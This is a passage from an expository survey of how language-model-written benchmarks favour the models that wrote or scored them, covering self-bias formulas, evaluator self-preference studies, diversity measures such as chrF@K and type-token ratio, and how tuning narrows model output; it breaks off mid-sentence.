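# Low diversity in generated test inputs as a source of evaluation bias, and seeded prompt variation as a remedy

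## Benchmarks written by language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare AI systems. People used to write the items for language models by hand, but language models increasingly write them too, and some models score better on tests they wrote than on tests from other sources. A model that writes hundreds of items tends to reuse the same content and phrasing, which is one suspected cause of the higher scores. A common remedy for this repetition is to vary the prompt at random, so that each item has its own topic, length or style.

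In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write 200 passages in Bemba, a language of Zambia. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models of 2025, translated every passage into English, and Claude scored the results. Claude's own translations scored best. The researchers repeated this with each of the other two models as author and scorer. The table gives the average rank of each model's translations, where 1 is best.

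| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Each model comes first on its own test, and Claude comes last on both of the others. At most one of the three orderings can be correct. Luck in the choice of passages is an unlikely explanation, because the authors' leads survived when Xu and colleagues resampled the passages 10,000 times. (The ranks in each column add up to less than 6 because the scorers often gave several translations the same mark, and tied translations shared the better rank.)

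### Why generate a test at all

The most obvious reason to generate a benchmark with a language model is cost. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $5 to generate an English test of 500 chat questions. It estimates the cost of a curated set of 500 real user questions at $500, and that of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at more than $100,000. The generated test ranked 86 percent of pairs among 22 models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, a site where people submit questions and vote between two answers. The figure was 73 percent for GPQA and 90 percent for the curated questions.

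Programming tests have also become cheap to produce. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents find and assemble software-engineering problems from a plain-language specification, at an average of 79 cents and 36 minutes per problem. Existing tools could run from start to finish on 189 of the 196 finished problems. Bouzenia and Pradel leave users to check whether the problems that run also measure what they should.

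Benchmarks written by people also become saturated, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines as the top models being statistically indistinguishable on them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found more saturation among older benchmarks and among those with more citations. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 were private. A laboratory can replace a generated benchmark with a new one, perhaps written by a stronger model.

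Many languages and settings have no suitable test. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on a translation project covering 204 languages, classes 150 of them as low-resource, meaning that each has fewer than a million public sentence pairs with any other language in the set. Writing a test by hand in such a language requires professional translators who are native speakers, and then separate reviewers. In healthcare and banking, real records exist, but privacy rules often keep them out of test sets.

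Generated tests are most useful in the languages with the least training text, but models also write worst in those languages. In preliminary trials by Xu and colleagues, three open models (Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen3-32B) could not produce any usable test material in low-resource languages.

### From prompt to score

The procedure behind the Bemba example has four steps.

1. A person writes a meta-prompt, a template that asks for one test item and has slots for attributes such as topic and style. A program fills the slots with randomly drawn values, the seed variables. The template in the Bemba study addresses the model as "a multilingual content creator and translation expert" and asks for an original text in the chosen language.
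2. The model returns a source text, the passage that other models will have to translate. It puts the passage between two fixed markers so that a program can cut it out. Repeating this 200 times yields the test. Some templates also request a reference translation, a model answer for comparison.
3. Each model under test receives the source text with a short instruction to translate it and add nothing else.
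4. A model or a metric scores each translation. Averaging the scores, or ranking the models passage by passage, gives the final order.

The same steps work for chat. There the source text is a user's question, and the models under test answer it.

These steps involve a generator that writes the source texts, the tested models that translate or answer, and an evaluator that scores their output. One model can fill all three roles, as Claude did on its own Bemba test, but the procedure doesn't require this. Pombal and colleagues first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both generator and evaluator, then tried seven generators with seven evaluators in every combination. The resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking on 63 to 85 percent of pairs, depending on the combination.

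Separating the roles of writer and scorer also helps researchers find the source of an advantage. In the full-benchmark setting, which the papers call "LLM-as-a-benchmark", the same model writes the test and scores it. If Claude does both, a good result for Claude could come from passages that suit it or from lenient scoring. In the generator-only setting ("LLM-as-a-testset"), a model writes the passages but an independent metric does the scoring, so the model can't benefit from scoring itself leniently. Xu and colleagues tested both settings, and a third in which people wrote the texts and a model only scored the translations. They use the term self-bias for the advantage a model gains in any of these settings, relative to how it fares when other models do the writing or scoring.

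FLORES-200, one of four tools in their experiments, supplies the human texts. It is the test set of the *No Language Left Behind* project and consists of 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, which professionals translated into the project's other languages. Most of the sentences are about travel, and they average about 20 words, according to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which describes the earlier edition. The Bemba text is therefore human translation rather than original writing, which limits its use as a standard for how varied Bemba writing is.

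MetricX-QE is a neural network that estimates translation quality from the source text and the translation, without a reference translation. Lower scores are better. It is separate from the three models under test, though Google developed both it and Gemini.

chrF measures how far two texts overlap in short sequences of characters. Its usual job is to compare a translation with a reference, but it can just as well compare two source texts and so show how alike they are.

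The last tool is a language model acting as judge. It reads the source and the translation, writes an explanation, and gives a mark from 1 ("Inadequate") to 6 ("Outstanding") for accuracy, grammar, naturalness, terminology, completeness and technical precision.

### An unrepresentative test and a self-favouring one

Low diversity can distort the results of a generated test in two ways that are easy to confuse. The test may no longer represent the task, which makes its scores misleading for models in general. It may also favour the model that wrote it, making that model look better than it is.

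If most of the 200 Bemba passages were about mobile phones and built from the same few sentences, a high score would show that a model can translate that kind of passage, but a clinic would learn very little from it about how the model handles patient leaflets. This would not necessarily favor the model that wrote the passages, since a competent rival might translate them equally well. If the passages instead covered everything a Bemba reader meets, in the right proportions, but in odd phrasing that only the model that wrote them reliably understood, the comparison would be unfair despite the good range of subjects.

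Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, use four criteria to judge how well a test represents its task. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of case that appear in the test. Diversity is the amount of variation among the items, both overall and within each kind. Content realism means that real users would bring the situations in the test to the model, and stylistic realism means that they would word them as the test does. A test can have full coverage and poor diversity if it includes every kind of case but its items present each one in the same way. Truong and colleagues warn that increasing diversity can also make items implausible or move them out of scope. None of the four criteria involves comparing the score of the model that wrote the test with other models' scores, so a test could do well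 on all of them and still be unfair.

Tests written by people can also be unrepresentative. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) examined FLORES+, the current version of FLORES-200, in four languages, including Jinghpaw, which is spoken in northern Myanmar. A native speaker checked the first 50 Jinghpaw translations and found only one correct. Part of the problem was the English source text, since Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing, and no native word for spring because the region does not have four seasons. The researchers also trained translation models on good everyday Jinghpaw. These models did poorly on FLORES+ but improved significantly on a separate test closer to ordinary use. A comparison with FLORES-200 therefore has its own weaknesses.

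Model-written tests can be flawed without favoring the model that wrote them. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-made reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). The new versions were mostly easier, and on CondaQA the ranking of the five tested models changed. GPT-4-Turbo was second on the human questions, with 76.7 percent correct. On its own questions it scored 79.7 percent but dropped to fourth, while GPT-4o went from last to first.

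This ranking is distorted, but the model that wrote the questions fell relative to the others. That doesn't rule out favoritism. GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-4-Turbo, so the company's models may have had some advantage. On one DROP measure, the share of question pairs with both answers right, the model that wrote the questions gained the most, from 28 to 56 percent. Gill and colleagues did not measure diversity, so their result separates the two kinds of damage but doesn't link either to repetition.

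*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in the same direction in a larger experiment. Six to eight models wrote 16,669 questions for nine tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and ten to twelve models answered them. Models usually had only a modest advantage on questions from their own family, and in one test with additional families the advantage was not always positive. Some of the generated tests preserved an established ranking much better than others. A program could check the answers to most of the questions, and only about 22 percent of the responses needed a model as judge. Translation depends much more on the evaluator's judgment, which may partly explain why the Bemba results look so much starker.

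A test can represent its task fairly well and still favour the model that wrote it, though the best evidence for this comes from older and smaller models. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) measured the two properties separately, with six models writing test data and six taking the tests. When Mixtral-8x7B wrote pairs of tweets and news sentences for a task of judging similarity, the order of the six models correlated with their order on real data at 0.77 or 0.94, depending on the metric (1 would be a perfect match). Yet Mixtral-8x7B's advantage on its own data was 0.223 on a scale from −1 to 1, the largest in the study. When Llama-3-8B wrote political texts for a task of finding and labelling names, the correlation was only 0.43, but Llama-3-8B did slightly worse on its own data than its results on other models' data would suggest. With six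 models, a few swapped places change these correlations a lot, so the two cases show that favouring the author and representing the task poorly can occur separately, but not how often they do.

A test can unfairly favor the model that wrote it and still agree closely with the human ranking. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs. If a test wrongly lifts its author from fifth place to first, four of those pairs change order, and agreement falls by less than two percentage points. The $5 test's 86 percent agreement therefore can't rule out a substantial advantage for the model that wrote it.

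Researchers can only check whether a test represents its task by comparing it with real material or human judgements, and both are scarce for Bemba. Favouritism is easier to check for, because the same models can also take tests that other models wrote.

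## How self-favouring is measured

A model that comes first on its own test may simply be the best model. To tell whether the test favours it, researchers need an estimate of how the model would do on a fair test. Xu and colleagues take that estimate from tests that rival models wrote and scored. Other researchers use human-written tests or human scores.

### The rank formula

Xu and colleagues, whose study first appeared as *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, calculate self-bias from the models' average ranks. If r(A, B) is the average rank of model A on model B's test, the self-bias of A is:

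bias(A) = r(A, A) − the mean of r(A, B) over all other models B

A negative value means the model ranks better on its own test than on its peers' tests. In the Bemba example, Gemini's average rank was 1.00 on its own test, 1.52 on GPT-4.1's and 1.70 on Claude's, so its self-bias is 1.00 − (1.52 + 1.70)/2 = −0.61. These ranks come from the resampling exercise, and the value in the paper's main results is slightly different, at −0.591.

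The formula compares the same model's results across tests, so being a good translator doesn't count as self-bias. A model that ranks first on every test has a self-bias of zero.

Besides Bemba, Xu and colleagues ran the same experiment in Aymara (spoken in the Andes), Luo (spoken in Kenya and Tanzania) and Kurdish, again with 200 passages from each model. The models also wrote reference translations, which the evaluators never used. The models ran at temperature 0, so they always picked the most probable next word. The table gives each model's self-bias when it both wrote and scored the test.

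| Source language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | −0.591 | −0.202 | −0.617 |
| Aymara | −0.157 | −0.315 | −0.617 |
| Luo | −0.300 | −0.508 | −0.540 |
| Kurdish | 0.005 | −0.150 | −0.425 |

Eleven of the twelve figures are negative, and the twelfth, Gemini on Kurdish, is practically zero. (English source texts produced much smaller figures.)

One possible explanation is that a model asked to supply a reference translation with each passage avoids anything it can't translate. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the Bemba and Aymara tests and asked only for the source text. All six figures stayed negative, ranging from −0.253 to −0.763, and four were larger than before.

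### Ties and lenient scoring

The formula works properly only if an average rank of 1.5 means the same thing on every test, and ties prevent this. Without ties, the three ranks for a passage add up to 6. Because tied translations share the better rank, the Bemba averages add up to only 3.85 on Gemini's test, 4.63 on GPT-4.1's and 4.41 on Claude's.

A lenient evaluator gives top marks more often, which produces more ties and improves every model's rank. In an extreme case, when Gemini scored its own Chinese-to-English test, the three models averaged 6.000, 5.998 and 5.998 out of 6, so almost every translation must have tied for first place. This is one reason Xu and colleagues focused on languages in which the models still make mistakes.

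The same thing happened to a lesser degree in Bemba. GPT-4.1 had an average rank of 1.21 on Gemini's test, compared with about 1.36 on the other two. Taken literally, the formula would imply that Gemini favours GPT-4.1, a competitor.

A simple correction, which Xu and colleagues do not make, is to subtract the part of the advantage that all the models share. The three models together averaged 1.283 on Gemini's test and 1.507 on the other two tests, so about 0.22 of Gemini's 0.61 advantage was common to all three. Subtracting it leaves a self-bias of −0.39. The same calculation changes GPT-4.1's figure from −0.20 to −0.36 and Claude's from −0.62 to −0.67.

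Statisticians would reach these numbers by removing the row and column averages from the table of ranks. The row average reflects how good a translator is, and the column average reflects how favourable a test's ranks are overall. Multiplying what remains by 1.5 puts it back on the scale of the original formula, which compares a model's own test with the other two rather than with the average of all three. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent factor, 4/3, for four groups of models. Its judges compare answers in pairs and split exactly one point each time, so no judge can give higher scores overall than another. Xu and colleagues could have got a similar guarantee by giving tied translations the average of the places they occupy, since the ranks would then always add up to 6.

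Over all four languages, the correction changes the average self-bias from −0.26 to −0.27 for Gemini, from −0.29 to −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.55 to −0.44 for Claude. Claude therefore no longer looks almost twice as biased as GPT-4.1. The mean of the three models stays at −0.37, because the correction only moves self-bias from one model to another, so leniency that helps all models equally can't explain the overall pattern. In practice, leniency won't help them quite equally, since a model that already ranks 1.00 can't improve.

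### Separating the writer's part from the scorer's

Xu and colleagues also measured self-bias when the models only wrote the test and MetricX-QE did the scoring, and when the models only scored translations of 200 FLORES-200 texts per language. The figures are averages over the four languages.

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-only (model writes) | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
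| Full-benchmark (model writes and scores) | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Evaluator-only (model scores human texts) | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Writing the test and scoring it both seem to produce self-bias. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources compound, which is true relative to the generator-only setting. Letting a model also score the test it wrote adds about 0.14 to self-bias for Gemini, 0.06 for GPT-4.1 and 0.46 for Claude.

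The evaluator-only figures fit this conclusion less well. If the two sources simply added up, the full-benchmark figures would be about −0.43 for Gemini, −0.68 for GPT-4.1 and −0.40 for Claude. Only Claude's actual figure is that large. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more self-bias when they scored translations of human texts than when they also wrote the test.

The revised paper warns that the evaluator-only figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different texts. The ranks may not be comparable either, because MetricX-QE's fine-grained scores should rarely tie, while the models' marks from 1 to 6 often do. A better experiment would have every model score every other model's passages, much as Pombal and colleagues combined seven generators with seven evaluators. Researchers could then change the evaluator while keeping the passages fixed, and see directly how much generating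 and evaluating each contribute.

### Other models as the yardstick

The rank formula uses a model's average rank on its peers' tests as the unbiased baseline, but those tests also favour the models that wrote them. Suppose three models are equally good, and each test ranks the model that wrote it first and the other two second or third equally often. Each model would average 1 on its own test and 2.5 on the others, for a self-bias of −1.5. On a fair test it would average 2, so its real advantage is only one place. The formula overstates the advantage by half because each rival's test ranks the rival first, which lowers the model's own rank. The overstatement shrinks as the number of models grows, and with eight it would be one seventh.

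The peers can also be wrong about quality. If Claude alone understood a difficult Bemba passage, it might correctly rank its own translation first while the other two evaluators missed the difference. The formula would count that as self-bias. Each estimate in the study relies on only two peers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be more reliable.

There is some evidence that the peers can run a sensible test when their own translations aren't in it. When Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each ran Bemba tests for three weaker open models, their rankings broadly agreed. Gemma3-27B had an average rank between 1.11 and 1.16 on all three tests, Mistral-Large-2411 between 1.62 and 1.68, and Qwen3-32B between 2.28 and 2.56. But these open models were further apart in quality, which made them easier to rank.

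Xu and colleagues also defend peer consensus by pointing out that self-bias persists when MetricX-QE does the scoring. This rules out the rival evaluators as the only cause, but the formula still depends on the rivals because it compares a model's rank on its own passages with its rank on passages the rivals wrote.

### Two other measures

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, use human-written tests as the yardstick. Their measure has two steps:

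relative performance(A) = score of A ÷ average score of a set of reference models

bias(A) = relative performance on A's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

A positive value means self-favouring. For example, suppose a model scores 66 percent on its own test, where the reference models average 60 percent. On a human test, both the model's score and the reference average are 50 percent. The model's relative performance is then 1.1 on the first test and 1.0 on the second, so the bias is 0.1. Dividing by the reference average adjusts for differences in difficulty between the tests.

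Seven models wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and Yuan and colleagues compared the results with two established human-written benchmarks. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Models may have seen a human-written benchmark during training, which makes it a less reliable baseline. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. A model that has seen the benchmark does unusually well on it, so its measured self-bias is too low. The other models look worse than they should by comparison, so their measured self-bias is too high.

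Yuan and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. When a model supplied the answer key for human-written questions, its relative performance rose by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. When it only reworded the questions, its relative performance rose by 0.021 and 0.006. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key is likely to give the same answer on the test and be marked correct. Translation tests without references have no answer key, but an evaluator that repeats its own misreadings could have a similar effect.

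Maheshwari and colleagues proposed an earlier measure in 2024, the bias factor. It subtracts the average score where Yuan and colleagues divide by it, and like the rank formula it uses other models' tests as the yardstick:

advantage(A, B) = score of A on B's test − average score of all models on B's test

bias factor(A) = advantage(A, A) − the mean of advantage(A, B) over all other models B

When calculated from the Bemba ranks instead of scores, the bias factor equals the corrected figures of −0.39, −0.36 and −0.67. (These are negative because a lower rank is better. With ordinary scores, a positive bias factor means self-favouring.) The bias factor therefore accounts for easy and lenient tests, but it still depends on rivals that may favour themselves.

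Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones don't. Their results support this only for the Mixtral family, where the smaller model averaged 0.061 over six datasets and the larger one 0.016. More than half of the smaller model's total came from the tweet-similarity task. In the GPT family, the larger model scored higher, at 0.033 against 0.019. The paper gives an average of −0.095 for Llama-3-70B, but this is the sum of the six results, and the mean is about −0.016. Llama-3-8B has a lower mean, about −0.035, so neither Llama model favoured its own data on average.

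| Measure | Yardstick | Sign of self-favouring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank formula (Xu and colleagues) | Ranks on rivals' tests | Negative | Ties and self-favouring rivals |
| Relative performance (Yuan and colleagues) | A human-written test | Positive | Models may have seen the human test |
| Bias factor (Maheshwari and colleagues) | Scores on rivals' tests, relative to the average | Positive | Self-favouring rivals |

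Some recent benchmark papers use a cruder check and compare a model's score on items from its own family with its score on the rest. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use external tools, reports an average advantage of only 0.5 percentage points, but individual models range from +28.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini to −19.0 for MiniMax-M3. GLM-5.1 came second overall with 50.3 percent, but on tasks from other families it scored 46.4, level with the third-placed model. These gaps are hard to interpret because the check doesn't adjust for difficulty, so GLM-5.1 may have scored higher on its own family's tasks because they were easier.

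Small samples can also make an advantage hard to detect. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of software version rules, found no model that did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse. But each model answered only 60 questions from its own family and 120 from the others. At around 75 percent accuracy, an advantage would have to reach about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant.

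*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) describes a more careful comparison using fictional patient records. The researchers had GPT-5.3 rewrite records written by Kimi, a Chinese model, which changed the author but not the patients. All four tested models were worse at retrieving information from the rewritten records than from the originals, and GPT-5.3 gained no advantage from having written them. This is good evidence against a large advantage in that task, though it involves only 100 patients and one change of author.

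### Favouritism or poor judgement

Researchers have studied evaluators for longer than they have studied generators, and they disagree about how much of the apparent self-preference is real. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the strongest recent evidence that self-preference exists. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Ansari and colleagues used the rank formula with the sign reversed. They allowed no ties, so leniency could not affect the ranks.

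All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models did. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average barely changed when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear which rankings were more accurate.

Other measures gave quite different results on the same answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a model marks every answer strictly but still ranks its own first. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4 percent of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first, so most of that preference may be deserved.

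Human scores help to separate deserved preference from bias. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) model an evaluator's score as the sum of its general leniency, a multiple of the human score, and a bonus for its own outputs, which is the self-bias. They add a separate bonus for models from the same family. Among nine models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a positive bonus, two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down. The rank formula builds on a 2024 framework that Spiliopoulou and colleagues criticise for assuming that models and people use the marking scale in the same way.

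Awuni and colleagues found that judge models preferred answers from their own family, even though no model judged its own output. Judges from each of the four families tested supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. The effect stayed about the same after controlling for human reviewers' verdicts on pairs where the reviewers agreed which answer was better. The reviewers agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so their verdicts can't rule out smaller differences in quality.

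The main challenge comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much reported self-preference is poor judgement on tasks the evaluator can't do well. Earlier studies often looked at cases where an evaluator's own answer was worse than another model's, and counted any vote for its own answer as bias. But an evaluator that can't tell the answers apart will choose its own about half the time by chance.

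Roytburg and colleagues replaced the evaluator's answer with an equally poor one from a third model and asked the evaluator to choose again. They counted as self-preference only how much more the evaluator favoured its own answer than the replacement. In 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

The translation test reused data from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measures self-preference by comparing a model's scores for its own responses with those of independent judges. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior translations an average 42.4 percent probability of being the better one, but only 3.1 percentage points of this were specific to its own work. This reduction averaged 83 percent across the three tested models, though all three still had a statistically significant preference for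 their own translations. Independent models rather than people decided which translations were inferior, so the labels may contain errors.

Some larger models kept more of their self-preference. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 percentage points. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, though largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference occurred mostly on questions that the evaluator had answered badly.

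This challenge is relevant to Bemba, and the conference summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses translation into a poorly covered language as its example. But random guessing can't explain the Bemba results, because an evaluator that guessed would rank its own translations no better than anyone else's, and each of the three models came first on its own test. Gemini's translations came first or tied for first on almost every passage that Gemini scored.

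Consistent misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation. An evaluator that misreads a Bemba word when translating will probably misread it again when scoring. It will then accept its own mistake and mark down another model's correct translation, even if it has no preference for its own style. Xu and colleagues did not test for this. They could do so by checking whether the evaluator gives an equally high mark to another model's translation with the same mistake.

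Either explanation would make the ranking unreliable for someone choosing a translator, but the remedies differ. A more competent evaluator would help with misunderstandings, while rewording the translations might help with a preference for familiar style. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to help with either. In a subset of 200 questions, Ansari and colleagues found an average self-preference of 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown.

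## How repetitive generated texts are

A model that often repeats the same words and phrases may translate the passages it generates better than other models can. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how similar a model's passages are to one another, how varied the vocabulary is within each passage, and how many passages get stuck repeating the same text.

### Resemblance between texts

chrF scores run from 0 to 100. Because chrF compares short sequences of characters rather than whole words, it picks up the overlap between related words such as "farmer" and "farming". This suits Bemba and Aymara, which build long words out of many small parts.

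The measure for a whole test, chrF@K, works as follows.

1. Take one text by model A and calculate its chrF score against every text by model B. If A and B are the same model, skip the comparison of the text with itself.
2. Average the K highest scores. Xu and colleagues set K to 5.
3. Do the same for all of A's texts and average the results.

In symbols, where s is a text by A, t is a text by B, and A wrote N texts:

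chrF@K(s, B) = (1/K) × the sum of the K highest values of chrF(s, t)

similarity(A, B) = (1/N) × the sum of chrF@K(s, B) over all texts s by A

When A and B are the same model, the result is the within-model similarity. Keeping only the closest matches reveals near-copies that an average over all passages would hide. If a passage scores 80 against five near-copies and 25 against the other 194 passages, its chrF@5 is 80, but its average over all 199 is about 26.

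The table gives the results for Bemba and Aymara. Each row shows how closely one model's texts match their nearest neighbours in each of the three sets.

| Language | Texts by | Against Gemini's set | Against GPT-4.1's set | Against Claude's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.76 | 32.70 | 32.03 |
| Bemba | GPT-4.1 | 32.28 | 37.78 | 31.63 |
| Bemba | Claude Opus 4 | 36.42 | 35.99 | 38.64 |
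| Aymara | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.78 | 32.19 | 32.58 |
| Aymara | GPT-4.1 | 33.52 | 40.79 | 32.44 |
| Aymara | Claude Opus 4 | 39.56 | 37.04 | 42.28 |

In all six rows, the model's texts match its own set best. Shared topics are unlikely to be the reason. Xu and colleagues number the topics in the same way for every model, which suggests that each text had a counterpart on the same topic in both of the other sets. The text's own set had no such counterpart, because the calculation leaves out the text itself.

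Scores within a column can't be compared directly. Claude's Bemba texts score 36.42 against Gemini's, while Gemini's score only 35.76 against one another, and the same pattern appears in Aymara. This would mean that Claude's texts resemble Gemini's more than Gemini's resemble one another, which seems unlikely. Claude's texts score fairly high against every set, possibly because they are longer. Standard chrF gives more weight to how much of the second text appears in the first than to the reverse, which favors a long first text.

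The table also has no row for human writing, so readers can't tell how much resemblance is normal. Any two Bemba texts will resemble each other somewhat because they share common prefixes and everyday words.

This pattern is much weaker in English. Each model still matches its own set best, but for Gemini and Claude the margin is only 0.1 to 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 to 5.2 points in Bemba and Aymara. GPT-4.1's margin is about 2 points in English, 5.5 in Bemba and 7.3 in Aymara.

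### Vocabulary within a text

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The nurse called the doctor" has five words, four of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.8. "The doctor called the clinic" also has a ratio of 0.8. Together, the two sentences have ten words, five of them distinct, so the ratio drops to 0.5. Longer texts generally have lower ratios because common words repeat and new ones appear less often.

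All three models used a less varied vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than the human texts from FLORES-200. An appendix to the first version of the study gives the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.8 is large. When the models wrote only source texts, the gap in the low-resource languages was 2.23 for Claude, 2.34 for GPT-4.1 and 3.19 for Gemini. In English, it ranged from 1.59 for Claude to 1.80 for Gemini. When the models also wrote reference translations, the gaps were smaller, at 1.1 to 1.4 in English and 1.8 to 2.3 in the other languages.

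These gaps probably exaggerate the difference in vocabulary. FLORES-200 items are single sentences of about 20 words, while the models were asked for a "short" or "medium" text with no word count. Generated texts that ran to several sentences would have lower ratios even if the writing were just as varied. The English result supports this, since these models have ample English vocabulary. Length is a weaker explanation for the wider gap in Bemba and Aymara, because the requested lengths were the same in every language.

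Cutting all the texts to the same number of words would remove most of the problem. Another solution is to adjust for length. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) does this by dividing the number of distinct word sequences by the number expected if the words were drawn at random.

### Texts that collapse into loops

Some of the low ratios come from texts that stop making sense. One of Gemini's Aymara passages begins with a reasonable description of mobile phones and their uses, then repeats the word "lurawinak" ("activities") dozens of times.

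Xu and colleagues count a text as degenerate if it contains at least ten repeating four-word sequences. Thirteen or fourteen copies of one word in a row would meet this threshold. By this definition, 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts were degenerate (89 of 400), as were 5.8 percent of GPT-4.1's (23 of 400) and none of Claude's. Gemini and GPT-4.1 both produced more degenerate texts in Aymara than in Bemba. Percentages elsewhere in the study imply counts of 52 and 37 for Gemini, and 15 and 8 for GPT-4.1.

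Loops also occur in well-covered languages. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop while working in Cursor, a programming tool. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8 percent of outputs when models received very little direction. The rate differed between model families, at 1.9 percent for DeepSeek and 10.3 percent for Qwen.

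### Which model repeats itself most

The measures disagree about this. Claude has the richest vocabulary and no loops, yet it also has the highest within-model similarity in both languages.

Both results can be true, because the type-token ratio measures word variety within a single text, while chrF@K measures similarity between texts. If a model wrote every passage with the same 60 words and used each word once, its type-token ratio would be perfect, but its within-model similarity would be very high. A passage that mostly repeats one word has a very low ratio but may not resemble the model's other passages. Gemini's loops could therefore make its texts appear more varied when measured by chrF@5.

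Claude's high similarity also depends on comparing different rows of the table, which is unreliable. A fairer measure takes the similarity of each model's texts to its own set and subtracts their average similarity to the other two models' sets. This margin is smallest for Claude, at 2.4 points in Bemba and 4.0 in Aymara, compared with 3.4 and 5.4 for Gemini and 5.8 and 7.8 for GPT-4.1. The subtraction roughly removes the effect of length, but it also hides any repetition of phrases that all three models overuse.

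Diversity measures often conflict. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* that standard measures gave inconsistent results on large generated datasets. When Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model's stories with those of a tuned version, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

None of the measures in the Bemba study captures meaning directly, so passages that made the same few points in different words could score as varied on all of them. This limitation also applies to the later experiment in which Xu and colleagues used chrF@K to select the more diverse texts.

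### Why tuned models narrow their output

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then tune it on example answers, on human preferences, and often on tasks with checkable solutions. Karouzos and colleagues traced diversity through these stages in Olmo 3, whose developers release the intermediate versions. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two fully tuned models retained only 38 and 34 percent of the base model's diversity.

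The choice of training examples had a large effect on diversity. One model trained on reasoning examples written by two other models and lost 62 percent of its diversity. A second model started from the first and trained on examples from more sources, which reduced the loss to 38 percent. Preference training then removed another 23 percentage points. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, kept 93 percent of their diversity on average.

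Human preferences may also push models towards conventional text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters like familiar wording for its own sake, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model a rater's score as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

where a positive α means that more predictable text earns a higher score at the same quality. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness, but their ratings for helpfulness could differ. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

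Tuning on such rewards exaggerates the base model's favourites. For answers of equal quality, the best policy under the usual training objective is

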